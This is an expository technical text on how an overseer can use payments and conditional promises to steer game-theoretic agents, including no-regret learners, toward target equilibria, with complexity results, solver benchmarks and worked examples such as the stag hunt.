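| 4 | 12 | 16 | 1,100% |
| 100 | 268 | 400 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 2,668 | 4,000 | 4.9% |
| 100,000 | 266,668 | 400,000 | 0.05% |

The possible excess is negligible with 100,000 outer agents, but with 100, the guarantee only caps the total at 400, which the overseer could achieve without an algorithm by paying everyone to move at once.

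The overseer can often improve the guarantee by rewriting the payoffs. For example, the central agent earns 5 or 4 against a cooperator. Subtracting 4 from both payoffs changes no payment, because payments depend only on the difference between them. Doing this wherever possible reduces both sums from 11 to 3 and the possible excess from 132 to 36.

Large payoff tables make the guarantee much weaker. The sums in the theorem run over all m × n entries, although Huang, Wang and colleagues describe the error in their introduction as linear in the number of central actions and the largest payoff. If each side has 50 actions and payoffs range from 0 to 100 with an average of 50, the possible excess is 37.5 million. Moving everyone at once costs at most 200 per outer agent, so the guarantee can improve on that limit only if there are more than 187,500 outer agents.

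The formula doesn't help in the exact-cover games either. In the six-element game with sets {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, it allows an excess of 704, while moving everyone at once costs 6. These games have more central actions than outer agents, whereas the method suits large populations with few choices. Huang, Wang and colleagues give drivers and retail customers as examples of such populations, because they far outnumber the choices open to them.

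### Agents on a line

The abstract of the paper says that the problem is easy when payoffs are single-peaked. A payoff is single-peaked if one point on a line is best and the payoff falls as the choice moves away from it. The theorem assumes considerably more than this:

- The central agent and the outer agents choose from the same set of points on a line.
- The central agent's payoff is exactly minus the sum of its distances to the outer agents.
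- Each outer agent's payoff depends only on its distance from the central agent. It is 0 at distance zero and falls as the distance grows, in the same way for every outer agent.

Huang, Wang and colleagues describe a service provider that wants to be close to its customers, who want to be close to it. The equilibria are the profiles in which everyone is at the same point. The theorem would not cover customers who each preferred a shop near their own home, although their payoffs would also be single-peaked.

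Under these assumptions, the overseer can find the exact best arrangement for each detour. Suppose the central agent is at r and the overseer wants it at r′, further to the right. Placing an outer agent outside the stretch between r and r′ only adds to the cost. The central agent's best response is the median of the outer agents' positions, and the overseer pays it the difference between its total distance to them from r′ and from the median.

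If an outer agent to the left of the median moves one step right, it gets one step closer to both the median and r′. The central agent's payment stays the same, so the overseer leaves every such agent at r, where it needs no payment. If an agent to the right of the median moves one step right, it gets closer to r′ but further from the median, which cuts the central agent's payment by 2. The overseer weighs this saving against the cost of moving the agent away from r. The comparison is the same for every agent on that side, so one position is best for all of them. The median agent may need a position of its own. The cheapest arrangement therefore uses at most three positions, and the overseer has at most n² combinations to try. (The last formula in the proof leaves out the payment to the median agent. The overseer has to include it to get the right answer, but the theorem still holds.)

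For example, suppose five outer agents and a central agent are all at point 0 on a line with points 0 to 10, and the overseer wants them at 10. An outer agent at distance d from the central agent loses d²/4. The cheapest way to move the central agent to 10 in a single detour is to keep two outer agents at 0, move one to 2 and move two to 4. This costs 9 for the outer agents and 32 for the central agent, so the transition costs 82.

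Moving one point at a time is far cheaper. The overseer pays three of the five outer agents 0.25 each to step one point ahead. That point becomes the median, and the central agent follows without payment. Ten such steps cost 7.5, and the whole transition costs 15. It takes 21 rounds, the limit of 2m − 1 for m = 11 central actions.

The argument needs exact distances for the central agent because they make the median its best response and let the overseer consider each outer agent separately. Both steps could fail if the central agent's payoff were only single-peaked, and the theorem does not show whether a fast method exists in that case.

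### What integer-programming solvers can do

To avoid rounding, an overseer can require whole numbers of agents from the start. The linear program then becomes an integer program, which is NP-hard in general, though powerful software exists for solving it. Each pair of central actions needs only one program, because an extra variable can represent the central agent's highest payoff. A game with 50 central actions and 50 outer actions needs 2,450 programs, each with 50 whole-number variables.

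The transition model takes the target equilibrium as given, but integer programming can also help choose it. In *The ZERO Regrets Algorithm*, Dragotto and Scatamacchia (2021) use integer programming to compute, list and select Nash equilibria in games where each player solves an integer program to choose a strategy.

Huang, Wang and colleagues report no experiments, so the evidence on how well solvers might perform comes from other problems. *Progress in mathematical programming solvers from 2001 to 2020* estimates that for integer programs with some continuous variables, better algorithms made solvers about 50 times faster and better hardware another 20 times, or 1,000 times in total, though the speed-up varied very widely between problems. In *Benchmarking Optimization Software*, a talk updated in March 2026, Mittelmann (2019) reports tests on 240 standard problems with a limit of two hours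 each. The commercial solver COPT solved 219 of them, while the open-source solvers HiGHS and SCIP solved 162 and 136 respectively.

Kidney exchange is a closer comparison, because it is also APX-hard and researchers have tested methods for solving it at realistic sizes. In *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange*, Barkel, Colley and colleagues (2025) ran 49 methods on 4,320 artificial cases that resemble those of the British programme. Each case had 50 to 1,000 patient–donor pairs and a time limit of one hour. When the aim was to arrange as many transplants as possible, the best method solved 2,152 of 2,160 cases, in 24 seconds on average. When every transplant had a random weight from 1 to 91, the best method solved 82 per cent. They judge that existing methods are probably sufficient for current real programmes.

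The difference is partly due to how much the optimum changes when a solver allows fractions. When the solver was counting transplants, the optimum changed by 0.09 on average in the best formulations. The true answer is a whole number in that case, so the solver can often use such a small gap to prove a solution optimal at once, as it did in the stag hunt with four outer agents. In the weighted cases, the gap was over 4.6. These cases are probably the better guide to paying agents, since the payments are usually sums of uneven amounts. Kidney exchange is also easier in theory, because fast methods can guarantee a result within a fixed factor of the optimum, which is impossible for payments.

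How the overseer formulates the problem may matter as much as the choice of solver. Barkel and colleagues compared 35 equivalent formulations of kidney exchange using the same solver. It solved 1,845 of the 4,320 cases with the worst formulation and 3,671 with the best.

When the central agent has two actions, the problem is knapsack, which solvers handle very well. da Silva, de Queiroz and Schouery (2026), in *Solving Hard Instances from Knapsack and Bounded Knapsack Problems*, note that a solver from 1999 takes close to linear time on most test cases. In 2022, other researchers built 3,240 deliberately hard cases, with 400 to 1,200 items and a great many almost equally good solutions. Only 263 remained unsolved after two hours, and all had a weight limit of 10 billion. This fits the theory, in which knapsack is hard only when the numbers are very long. On the full set of 3,240, da Silva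 and colleagues' new solver is several times faster than the old one.

General solvers still fail on some very small integer programs. In the market split problem, a company must divide its retailers between two divisions so that each division gets exactly the intended share of demand for every product. According to *Solving the Market Split Problem with Lattice Enumeration* (Wassermann, 2025), conventional solvers reportedly handle test cases with up to 7 products and 60 retailers. Wassermann's specialised method found solutions for up to 14 products and 130 retailers, but listing every solution was possible only up to 9 products. Listing them all takes the same kind of exhaustive search as proving that none exists.

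The market split problem is hard because a single choice has to satisfy many exact conditions at once. Finding a free path in the exact-cover games is hard for a similar reason, since the chosen sets must contain every element exactly once. An overseer that insists on paying nothing, or almost nothing, is therefore more likely to face this difficulty than one with a larger budget.

Solvers also find good solutions more often than they can prove them optimal. Mittelmann reports that on 233 test problems that have a solution, HiGHS found one for 212 but proved optimality for only 97. An overseer always has some payment plan, because it can pay everyone to move at once. If it stops the solver early, it has the best plan found so far and a lower bound on the cost of any plan. If the plan costs 1,000 and the bound is 950, the overseer is overpaying by at most 50. The gap is also 50 when the plan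 costs 50 and the bound is 0, but then the overseer doesn't know whether a free path exists.

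## Promises that need not be paid

When the stepwise overseer moves all four agents of the stag hunt in a single round, it pays 12 to cover losses that no agent suffers. It could instead promise to compensate an agent only if the others fail to move. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2004) worked out what such promises can achieve in *K-Implementation*. Their overseer can only commit to payments of zero or more, though each payment may depend on what every agent does. It cannot change the rules of the game, forbid an action or fine anyone.

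Monderer and Tennenholtz assume only that agents avoid dominated actions. One action dominates another if it never earns the agent less, whatever the other agents do, and earns it more in at least one case. The agents don't have to play an equilibrium, predict one another or know one another's payoffs. A set of promises is a k-implementation if the overseer wants every combination of undominated actions and would owe at most k for any one of them. Promises attached to other combinations don't count towards k, however large they are.

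### Two agents and two servers

In their opening example, two agents each choose a fast or a slow server, and a server that both choose runs at half speed. Each cell gives agent 1's payoff first:

| | Agent 2: fast | Agent 2: slow |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: fast | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| Agent 1: slow | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

The overseer wants the two agents to use different servers. Both ways of splitting them are equilibria, but agents that choose independently may still pick the same server. The overseer therefore promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both use the fast server, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both use the slow one.

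Agent 1 now does better with fast whatever agent 2 chooses, since it earns 13 instead of 4 if agent 2 is on fast, and 6 instead of 2 if agent 2 is on slow. Agent 2 does better with slow whatever agent 1 chooses, since it earns 4 instead of 3 if agent 1 is on fast, and 12 instead of 6 if agent 1 is on slow. So agent 1 takes the fast server, agent 2 takes the slow one, and the overseer owes nothing.

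The promises are larger than they need to be. Promising 1 to agent 1 and 4 to agent 2 would make the same two actions dominant, because an action is dominant if it beats the alternative in one case and matches it in the other.

This scheme always gives agent 1 the better server. For a fairer result, the overseer can toss a coin, tell each agent privately which server to use, and promise a large payment to any agent that obeys while the other does not. Obeying is then a dominant strategy, so each agent earns 5 on average and the overseer still pays nothing. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that this method works for every correlated equilibrium, meaning a random plan that each agent would follow if it expected the others to follow it.

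### The price of a single outcome

Suppose the overseer wants one particular strategy profile z, in which agent i plays zᵢ and the others play z₋ᵢ. If Uᵢ is agent i's payoff, the lowest possible price is

k(z) = sum over all agents i of { max over actions a of [Uᵢ(a, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ)] }.

Each term is the most that an agent could gain by leaving the target alone.

The overseer can't pay less than this. For z to be the only surviving profile, each agent's target action has to dominate its other actions, so it must be at least as good as any of them when the other agents play their targets. The overseer therefore has to make up whatever the agent would gain by switching. It doesn't have to pay more than that. It can promise enough to make the target action best when other agents deviate, and it never has to pay those promises because the other agents' target actions are also dominant, so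 they play them.

At a Nash equilibrium, no agent gains by being the only one to change strategy, so every term is zero. At any other profile, at least one term is positive. A profile in which no agent randomises therefore costs nothing exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium. Anyone who knows the payoffs can compute the price quickly by comparing what each agent would get from each of its actions if the others kept to the target profile.

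The same sum is the smallest payment that keeps agents at an outcome once they are there. So if the agents believe an overseer's conditional promises, the overseer can move them to an outcome from any starting point for no more than it costs to keep them there.

Eidenbenz, Pignolet and colleagues (2011), in *Cost and Complexity of Harnessing Games with Payments*, illustrate the formula with two arrested bank robbers, who can each stay silent, testify against the other or confess. The table shows how many years of a four-year sentence a prisoner avoids:

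| | Other is silent | Other testifies | Other confesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Testify | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Confess | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without outside promises, both prisoners testify and each serves three years. Their gang boss would prefer both to stay silent. If one stays silent, the other gains 1 by testifying, so the boss has to pay them 1 each, or 2 in total.

The police prefer that both prisoners confess, and they can bring this about without paying anything. If one prisoner confesses, the other's payoff is 0 whatever he does, so joint confession is an equilibrium. The police promise two years off to a prisoner who confesses while the other testifies, and freedom plus a reward worth one more year to a prisoner who confesses while the other stays silent. These promises make confessing each prisoner's best choice. Since both confess, neither promise applies, and each serves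 four years instead of three.

Promises that cost nothing to keep can leave agents worse off, and they work for anyone the agents believe. An outsider could move a group of agents into an unsafe equilibrium as cheaply as an overseer could move them out of it.

### The stag hunt at no cost

In the four-agent stag hunt, joint cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, so its price falls from 8 to 0. The overseer makes these promises:

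| To whom | Condition | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Central agent | It cooperates and no outer agent does | 6 |
| Central agent | It cooperates and exactly one outer agent does | 3 |
| Each outer agent | It cooperates and the central agent plays safe | 2 |

Each promised payment equals what the agent would otherwise lose by cooperating. With these promises, cooperating is never worse for an agent than playing safe, and it is better when the others cooperate. All four agents cooperate in the first round, so none of the conditions for payment is met. The overseer can then withdraw its promises.

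The overseer saves this money without needing cleverer agents. Myopic agents, which value each promise by looking at the previous round, expect the same sums that the stepwise overseer pays for a one-round move, and they respond in the same way. But here what the overseer owes depends on what happens in the new round, so the bill drops from 12 to 0.

Conditional promises also remove the computational difficulty. The target of the exact-cover games is an equilibrium, so the overseer can reach it without paying anything, whether or not the list contains an exact cover. In the six-element games, the overseer can promise the central agent 4 if it goes to finish while at least one outer agent does not, and promise each outer agent 1 if it goes to finish while the central agent does not. The same promises work for the list {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and for the list {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5}, although a stepwise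 overseer has to pay 2 for the second list.

### What the promises require

A stepwise overseer can pay an agent after seeing only that agent's action. An overseer that makes conditional promises has to observe all the agents, because the amount it owes one depends on what the others did. The agents also have to know what they would receive in situations that are never supposed to happen and, most importantly, believe that the overseer would pay.

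A promise has less effect on an agent that doubts it. Suppose an outer agent thinks the overseer would honour its promise of 2 with probability q, and expects the central agent to cooperate with probability p. Cooperating then earns it an average of 5p + 2q(1 − p), while playing safe earns 4p + 2(1 − p). With no promise, it cooperates only if p is above 2/3. That threshold falls to 1/2 if q is 0.5, and to 1/6 if q is 0.9. A partly believed promise therefore still helps, but whether it works depends on what the agent expects from its partner.

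If agents think the overseer has an even chance of paying, it could offer them twice as much. This restores dominance but doubles what the overseer might owe, and agents may find the larger promise even harder to believe. A successful promise also builds little trust, because it never falls due and the agents never see the overseer pay.

The overseer can prove its ability to pay by setting money aside. In the stag hunt it needs 6, which covers what it would owe if the central agent cooperated alone or if all three outer agents cooperated without it. It never owes both kinds of payment at once, because one requires the central agent to cooperate and the other requires it to play safe. A stepwise overseer spends 8, whereas this one gets its 6 back. *Game Implementation* (Chen, Layegh Khavidaki and colleagues, 2023) points to blockchain platforms such as Ethereum as a new setting for incentive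 schemes, since people can write programs there that lock and transfer tokens. An overseer could lock its reserve in such a program, but the program would still need a reliable record of what the agents did.

If the agents can reason about one another, a reserve of 4 is enough. The overseer promises two of the outer agents 2 each if they cooperate while the central agent plays safe. Those two now have no reason to play safe. If the central agent knows this, it can expect to earn at least as much by cooperating as by playing safe, whatever the third outer agent does. The third outer agent then cooperates too. Monderer and Tennenholtz avoid this kind of plan because it works only if each agent is confident that the others are rational.

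The overseer may also have to pay when agents make mistakes. If each of the four agents plays safe by accident in 1 per cent of rounds, the overseer pays an average of about 0.06 per round while the promises remain in force. Most of this comes from rounds in which the central agent makes this mistake and the three cooperating outer agents collect 2 each.

Collusion could be more expensive, and Monderer and Tennenholtz leave it for later work. In the server game with promises of 10, the agents earn 10 in total if they behave as intended. If they both use the fast server, agent 1 collects its promise and they earn 16 in total, which they can share. The smaller promises of 1 and 4 remove this incentive to collude, because a collision then earns them at most 8 in total.

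Reducing the promises isn't enough when the target equilibrium is worse for the agents. Suppose cooperating in the stag hunt means covering up mistakes, and the overseer wants all four agents to play safe. Joint safe play is an equilibrium, so in theory the overseer would pay nothing, and promises of at most 3 make playing safe a dominant strategy. But the four agents earn 30 in total by covering up and 12 by playing safe. If they could make binding agreements with one another, they would keep covering up and ignore the promises.

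### Accepting more than one outcome

An overseer may want to rule out a few dangerous actions and leave the rest to the agents, since it often has no single outcome in mind. In that case it divides each agent's actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones and must ensure that some acceptable action dominates every unacceptable one.

An overseer can pay much less if it accepts any of several safe outcomes instead of insisting on one. Suppose two agents each choose heads or tails. Agent 1 earns 10 if they match, agent 2 earns 10 if they differ, and the loser gets 0. Each can also take an unsafe shortcut that always pays 1 more than heads. To rule out the shortcut, the overseer promises each agent 1 for choosing heads, plus a little extra if the other takes the shortcut. It never owes more than 2. If it insisted on one particular combination of heads and tails, it would have to pay at least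 10, because the loser could gain that much by switching. Eidenbenz and colleagues give a similar game in which a set of four combinations costs 2 but any one of them alone costs 11, and they show that the gap can be arbitrarily large.

Some sets of actions cost the overseer nothing. Chen and colleagues call a set a promise-Nash equilibrium if, for each agent and each action outside the set, some action inside it does at least as well no matter which actions the others choose from within the set. If the set contains only one action for each agent, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. The overseer can cover cases in which other agents stray outside the set with promises that never fall due.

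The test is quick to run. *Mechanism Design by Creditability* (Eidenbenz, Oswald and colleagues, 2007) had already shown that a bankrupt overseer can efficiently decide whether it can implement given profiles for free. Chen and colleagues state that a set costs nothing only if it passes the test, but the proof in the full version, *Game Implementation* (2022), assumes that the whole set survives. An overseer that only wants to exclude bad actions doesn't need the whole set to survive. If its acceptable set fails the test, some smaller part may still pass, which is enough, but finding that part is the hard problem.

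### Choosing which action will dominate

Chen and colleagues prove that finding such a part is NP-hard with only two agents and no budget. Their proof, like the one for free transition paths, starts from exact cover. Each element becomes an unacceptable action, and each pairing of an element with a set that contains it becomes an acceptable action. In their lists, every element appears in exactly three sets, but a shorter list shows the idea.

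Take the sets {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {4, 5, 6}. Agent 1 can name element 3 alone, which is unacceptable, or name it as part of {1, 2, 3} or of {3, 4, 5}. Its payoffs depend on what agent 2 names:

| Agent 1 names | 3, in {1, 2, 3} | 1 or 2, in {1, 2, 3} | 3, in {3, 4, 5} | 4 or 5, in {3, 4, 5} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 alone | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3, in {1, 2, 3} | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, in {3, 4, 5} | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

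The unacceptable action does as well as each acceptable one in half the cases and better in the other half. To make the second row dominate the first, the overseer has to promise agent 1 money for the cases in the last two columns. Those promises are free only if agent 2 never names anything in {3, 4, 5}, so the overseer also has to make all those actions dominated for agent 2. Elements 4 and 5 then have to rely on {4, 5, 6}, so the choice made for one unacceptable action limits the choices for the others.

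Agent 2's payoffs prevent any element from being left out. Agent 1 tries to name the same element as agent 2, while agent 2 tries to name the element after agent 1's, with 1 following 6. If an action for one element survives, an action for the next must survive too, and so on through all six. The overseer can therefore avoid paying only if the sets it relies on together contain each element exactly once, as {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} do here.

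If the third set were {2, 5, 6}, the overseer would need {1, 2, 3} for element 1 and {3, 4, 5} for element 4. Neither acceptable action for element 3 would then match the unacceptable one in all four columns, and the overseer would have to risk paying at least 1.

A payment of 1 is always enough in these games, because the overseer can pick a single profile in which both agents name the same element in the same set. Agent 1 cannot gain by deviating from this profile, and agent 2 would gain only 1 by naming the next element. Determining whether the overseer can avoid this payment is hard. As with transition paths, no fast algorithm can approximate the minimum payment within any multiplicative factor unless P = NP.

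With two agents, the overseer can always calculate the cost of steering them to each individual profile and choose the cheapest, since there are only as many profiles as cells in the payoff table. This may cost more than steering them to a set of profiles, as the heads-or-tails game shows. To find the cheapest set, known methods try every way of assigning each unacceptable action an acceptable one to dominate it. An agent with ten acceptable actions and three unacceptable ones has 1,000 possible assignments. With thirty unacceptable actions, it has 10³⁰.

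Monderer and Tennenholtz hoped that the problem would become easier if every acceptable action had to survive. They call this exact implementation, and it suits an overseer that wants to leave agents as much freedom as possible. Chen and colleagues prove that it is also NP-hard, with two agents and a budget of 1. Their proof starts from the problem of colouring a network's points with three colours so that linked points differ. Each point becomes an unacceptable action, and the overseer must choose one of its three coloured versions to dominate it. If two linked points get the same colour, the overseer owes each agent 1 at the same time, which exceeds its budget.

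| What the overseer wants | Can it pay nothing? | Can it stay within a positive budget? |
|---|---|---|
| One named profile | Easy to decide | Easy to decide |
| A set that survives whole | Easy to decide | NP-hard with two agents |
| Any part of an acceptable set | NP-hard with two agents | NP-hard with two agents |

### Large networks of simple agents

The two-agent games are hard because each agent has many actions. Games with many agents might be easier if each agent has a simple choice and responds to only a few others. Such games are at least easy to write down. A full payoff table for 100 agents with two actions each would need about 10³² numbers, but 1,600 are enough if each agent's payoff depends only on its own action and those of three neighbours.

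Chen and colleagues prove that the overseer's problem is still NP-hard in this case. Their proof uses one agent for each set in an exact-cover problem and one for each element, and links each element agent to the agents for the three sets that contain it. A set agent chooses "in" or "out", and both actions are acceptable and have a payoff of 0. An element agent has one acceptable action, with a payoff of 0, and one unacceptable action, with a payoff of 0 if exactly one of its three neighbours is in and 1 otherwise.

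The set agents are indifferent, so the overseer can direct them by promising tiny payments. The element agents need no compensation only if each element belongs to exactly one chosen set, which again means that the chosen sets form an exact cover.

Here each element agent has just one acceptable action, so the overseer has to choose only what the set agents should do, but 100 set agents allow about 10³⁰ combinations. Once every agent's action is specified, the overseer can still use the price formula to calculate the total payment in moments. The problem therefore arises only when the overseer wants some acceptable equilibrium but hasn't specified which one. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the problem gets easier if each agent has only two neighbours or if the network is a tree.

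Results are better for supermodular games, in which the benefit of a higher action grows as others choose higher actions. The stag hunt is an example if cooperating counts as the higher action, because the advantage of cooperating over playing safe rises from −2 to 1 when the partner cooperates. *Complexity and Algorithms of K-implementation* (Deng, Tang and Zheng, 2016) gives a fast algorithm for supermodular games, but the algorithm minimises the largest payment to any one agent instead of the total. The total cost of such a scheme is at most the lowest possible total multiplied by the number of agents, so the guarantee weakens as the number of agents grows.

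### Errors in the early results

Several published claims about these problems were wrong. Monderer and Tennenholtz gave a proof in 2004 that implementing a set is NP-hard. They turned a logical formula into a game and argued that a budget of 2 would suffice exactly when some assignment of truth values satisfied the formula. Eidenbenz and colleagues found that a budget of 2 can also suffice when no assignment satisfies it, so the budget doesn't show whether the formula can be satisfied. They could not repair the argument, but they proved hardness for a different measure of cost, the average payment when agents choose at random among their undominated actions.

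Deng and colleagues gave the first replacement proofs in 2016. One needs six agents, and the other needs only two but counts an action as dominated if a random mixture of other actions does better. Both give the overseer a small positive budget. The 2023 proof by Chen and colleagues doesn't need the extra agents, the mixtures or the budget.

Monderer and Tennenholtz's fast algorithm for exact implementation was also wrong. It raises the promises to an agent by the same amount in every acceptable profile until the unacceptable actions are dominated. This wastes money when agents need compensation in different profiles. If one agent needs 10 in one profile and another needs 10 in a different profile, uniform promises cost 20, although 10 would be enough. Eidenbenz and colleagues found a game in which the algorithm's promises cost 5 and the optimum is 3.

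Chen and colleagues' own slower algorithm also failed in some games. They describe a game with two agents in which the overseer wants both of agent 1's actions to survive, although the first dominates the second. The algorithm finds no unacceptable action to eliminate, so it reports a cost of zero and promises nothing, which leaves the second action dominated. Their corrected version works when the other agents have enough unacceptable combinations of actions to make each acceptable action the best response to one of them. The overseer can promise money in those cases without having to pay it. The running time still grows exponentially with the number of unacceptable actions.

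It is also unsettled whether the general problem is NP-complete or only NP-hard. Deng and colleagues called it NP-complete, reasoning that anyone can quickly check a proposed table of promises. The full version of *Game Implementation* treats membership in NP as unproved. On a large network, the check may not be quick, because the overseer has to find the largest total payment among exponentially many surviving profiles. The overseer could then have trouble even confirming that proposed promises stay within its budget.

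## Paying agents that learn

The stepwise model assumes that agents respond to the previous round, and Monderer and Tennenholtz assume that agents never choose a dominated action. Agents that learn by trial and error may violate both assumptions, especially early on. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2024) assumes only that each agent has no regret in the long run.

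An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing its best single action in every round, with everything else unchanged. Suppose an agent plays the two-agent stag hunt 100 times, and its partner cooperates in 80 rounds and plays safe in 20. Always cooperating would have earned 400, and always playing safe 360. An agent that chose by coin toss in every round would have earned about 380, so its regret is about 20, or 0.2 per round. A no-regret learner's regret per round tends to zero as the number of rounds grows. Many standard learning algorithms keep total regret after T rounds below a constant multiple of √T, so their regret per round shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T.

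Agents can have no regret and still be at the worse equilibrium. If both always play safe, neither has any regret, because cooperating alone would have earned 0. Zhang and colleagues show four runs of learners in a version of the stag hunt, each starting from a different mixture of the two actions. Three end at the worse equilibrium.

### The steering problem

In the steering problem, the agents play the same game T times, and the overseer can add a payment of zero or more to each agent's payoff in every round. It has two goals as T grows:

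- The average payment per round tends to zero.
- The average distance between the agents' play and the target equilibrium tends to zero.

Without the first goal the problem would be trivial, because the overseer could pay for the target actions in every round. The first goal requires the average payment per round to tend to zero, but the total can still grow without limit. For example, if the total after T rounds is √T, the overseer pays 1,000 over a million rounds, or 0.001 per round, and the average keeps falling toward zero as T grows.

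### Why no fixed budget is enough

In the stepwise model, an overseer can spend a fixed sum, move the agents and stop. Zhang and colleagues prove that when the agents learn, no fixed total works for every run length. Their proof uses agents that wait until the money runs out.

In the two-agent stag hunt, such agents could both play safe as long as the overseer's offers leave joint safe play an equilibrium. To break that equilibrium, the overseer has to offer one agent more than 2 for cooperating alone. That agent would then cooperate while its partner kept playing safe, and the overseer would have to pay. With a total budget of B, this can happen fewer than B/2 times. The overseer would then have too little left to make such an offer, and both agents would play safe for good, without ever having cooperated in the same round.

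These agents still count as no-regret learners. Only the partner that plays safe while the other cooperates ever gives anything up. It forgoes 1 from the game and at most B in promised payments, so its total regret stays below (B/2)(B + 1), or 55 for a budget of 10. If a learner is allowed regret of up to √T over T rounds, 55 is within the limit for any run longer than about 3,000 rounds.

Monderer and Tennenholtz's conditional promises are no longer free when the agents are no-regret learners, because such a learner may play a dominated action many times, as long as its average loss vanishes. The number of these rounds can grow with the length of the run, and the overseer needs a large enough budget to last through them.

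### A small bonus and compensation

Zhang and colleagues give a simple scheme that achieves both goals in one-shot games, where each round consists of a single simultaneous move by all agents. The target must be an equilibrium in which no agent randomises, and all payoffs must lie between 0 and 1. In each round, the overseer pays a small bonus α to each agent that plays its target action, plus a further 1 as compensation if any other agent departs from the target.

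| What the others do | Agent's total from its target action | Agent's total from any other action |
|---|---|---|
| All play their targets | Equilibrium payoff + α | At most the equilibrium payoff |
| At least one departs | At least 1 + α | At most 1 |

The target action is therefore better by at least α, whatever the others do. The compensation works like the conditional promises of k-implementation, but learners also need the bonus. In the stag hunt, a promise of exactly 2 for cooperating alone makes cooperation dominant. But two learners could still keep playing safe forever without regret, because switching alone would earn each the same 2.

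The guarantee follows in four steps:

1. Each time an agent departs from its target action, it earns at least α less than it could have. An agent that departs k times therefore has a regret of at least αk.
2. Let R(T) be the most regret an agent can have when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. With payments included, totals can reach 3, so the limit becomes 3R(T). The theorem allows for 4R(T).
3. The n agents together therefore depart at most 4nR(T)/α times. As a share of all rounds, this is at most ε/α, where ε = 4nR(T)/T.
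4. An agent receives at most α per round in bonuses and, on average, at most ε/α in compensation. The sum α + ε/α is smallest when α = √ε, which makes it 2√ε.

A smaller bonus would save money while the agents are at the target, but it would let them stay away longer and so increase the compensation. With α = √ε, at least one agent departs from the target in at most a fraction √ε of the rounds. Zhang and colleagues measure distance by summing the absolute differences in the probabilities of all outcomes, so the distance is at most 2√ε. The average payment to each agent has the same bound.

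### How many rounds the guarantee takes

With ten agents and regret of at most √T, ε equals 40/√T. For a guarantee of 0.1, √ε must be 0.05, so √T is 16,000 and T is 256 million rounds. At one round per second, that would take about eight years. By then, the overseer might have paid each agent up to 25.6 million times the largest single-round payoff.

| Guarantee | 2 agents | 10 agents | 100 agents |
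|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16,384 rounds | 409,600 | 41 million |
| 0.2 | 640,000 | 16 million | 1.6 billion |
| 0.1 | 10 million | 256 million | 26 billion |
| 0.05 | 164 million | 4.1 billion | 410 billion |

Halving the guarantee takes 16 times as many rounds, because the guarantee shrinks only as T^(−1/4).

These figures are upper bounds that cover every game with payoffs between 0 and 1 and the least cooperative learners that the regret limit allows. An overseer that knows more about the game can often do much better. In the two-agent stag hunt, dividing all payoffs by 5 puts them between 0 and 1. The overseer promises an agent 0.6 if it cooperates while its partner plays safe, and nothing otherwise. Cooperating is then better by 0.2 whatever the partner does, and no agent's payoff plus payment exceeds 1. Each agent can play safe at most √T/0.2 = 5√T times in T rounds, so over 40,000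 rounds, at most 5 per cent include an agent playing safe. The average payment is at most 0.015. The general scheme needs up to 10 million rounds to guarantee the same 5 per cent, because its bonus of 0.05 gives the agents a much weaker reason to move.

The number of rounds needed also depends on the learning rule. If each agent's regret never exceeded 10, no matter how long the run lasted, ten agents would need 160,000 rounds instead of 256 million for a guarantee of 0.1.

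### Agents that hold out for payment

A no-regret learner can refuse the target action in only a limited number of rounds. In the example with ten agents and 256 million rounds, each agent may have regret of up to 48,000 once payments are included. An agent loses at least 0.05 each time it refuses, so it can refuse at most 960,000 times, or in about 0.4 per cent of the rounds.

An agent that plans ahead might keep refusing to get a better offer. Regret doesn't account for this motive, because it compares the agent's actions with an alternative under the same offers. If an overseer raises its offer whenever an agent refuses, the agent can have high regret and still earn more than a compliant one. The scheme of Zhang and colleagues removes this reason to refuse, because the overseer fixes the payment rule in advance and never improves it. The scheme works only if the overseer keeps to the rule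 even when a stubborn agent delays the whole group.

A common owner could exploit the compensation. With ten agents at the target and a bonus of 0.05 each, the overseer pays a total of 0.5 per round. If one agent permanently departs from the target, the other nine receive 1.05 each, and the total payment rises by 8.95 to 9.45. The departing agent earns less than it would by staying, so a no-regret learner acting for itself would not keep departing. But an owner that collects all ten agents' earnings would gain as long as the departure lowered their combined payoff from the game itself by less than 8.95 per round.

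### When the overseer sees only what happened

In many games the agents act in several steps, and one agent's move determines which situations the others face. An agent's strategy specifies what it would do in every possible situation, but a single round reveals only what it did in the situations that occurred.

If the overseer can observe whole strategies, Zhang and colleagues obtain much the same result as for one-shot games, with payments below a fixed cap and a guarantee that shrinks as T^(−1/4). If it sees only the course of play, no fixed cap works for every game. They prove this with a larger stag hunt, in which n agents each choose whether to cooperate or play safe. Chance picks one of n + 1 equally likely cases:

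- In n of the cases, a different single agent acts alone. It earns ½ by playing safe and 0 by cooperating.
- In the remaining case, all n agents act in turn, beginning with a randomly chosen one. If they all cooperate, each earns 1. As soon as one plays safe, the round ends and everyone gets 0.

The agents don't know which case they are in. If all the others cooperate, an agent earns 1/(n + 1) on average by cooperating and half as much by playing safe, so joint cooperation is an equilibrium. Joint safe play is also an equilibrium.

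Suppose everyone plays safe. An agent that starts to cooperate loses an average of ½ × 1/(n + 1), which the overseer has to make up. If the overseer paid the agent for cooperating when acting alone, the payments would never stop, because agents also act alone at the target. The overseer therefore has to pay in group rounds where this agent acts first and cooperates, and the next agent plays safe. Such rounds never happen at the target, but when all the other agents play safe, they have a probability of only 1/(n(n + 1)). The payment therefore has to exceed n/2 to make up for the agent's average loss.

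With three agents, the payment is 1.5. With 100 agents, it is 50, for an event that would occur about once in 10,100 rounds. The payment exceeds any cap set on the overseer if the game has enough agents. An overseer that could see whole strategies would instead pay the agent in every round for being ready to cooperate while the others were not. With 100 agents, slightly more than 0.005 per round would be enough, and the payments would end when the others' strategies changed.

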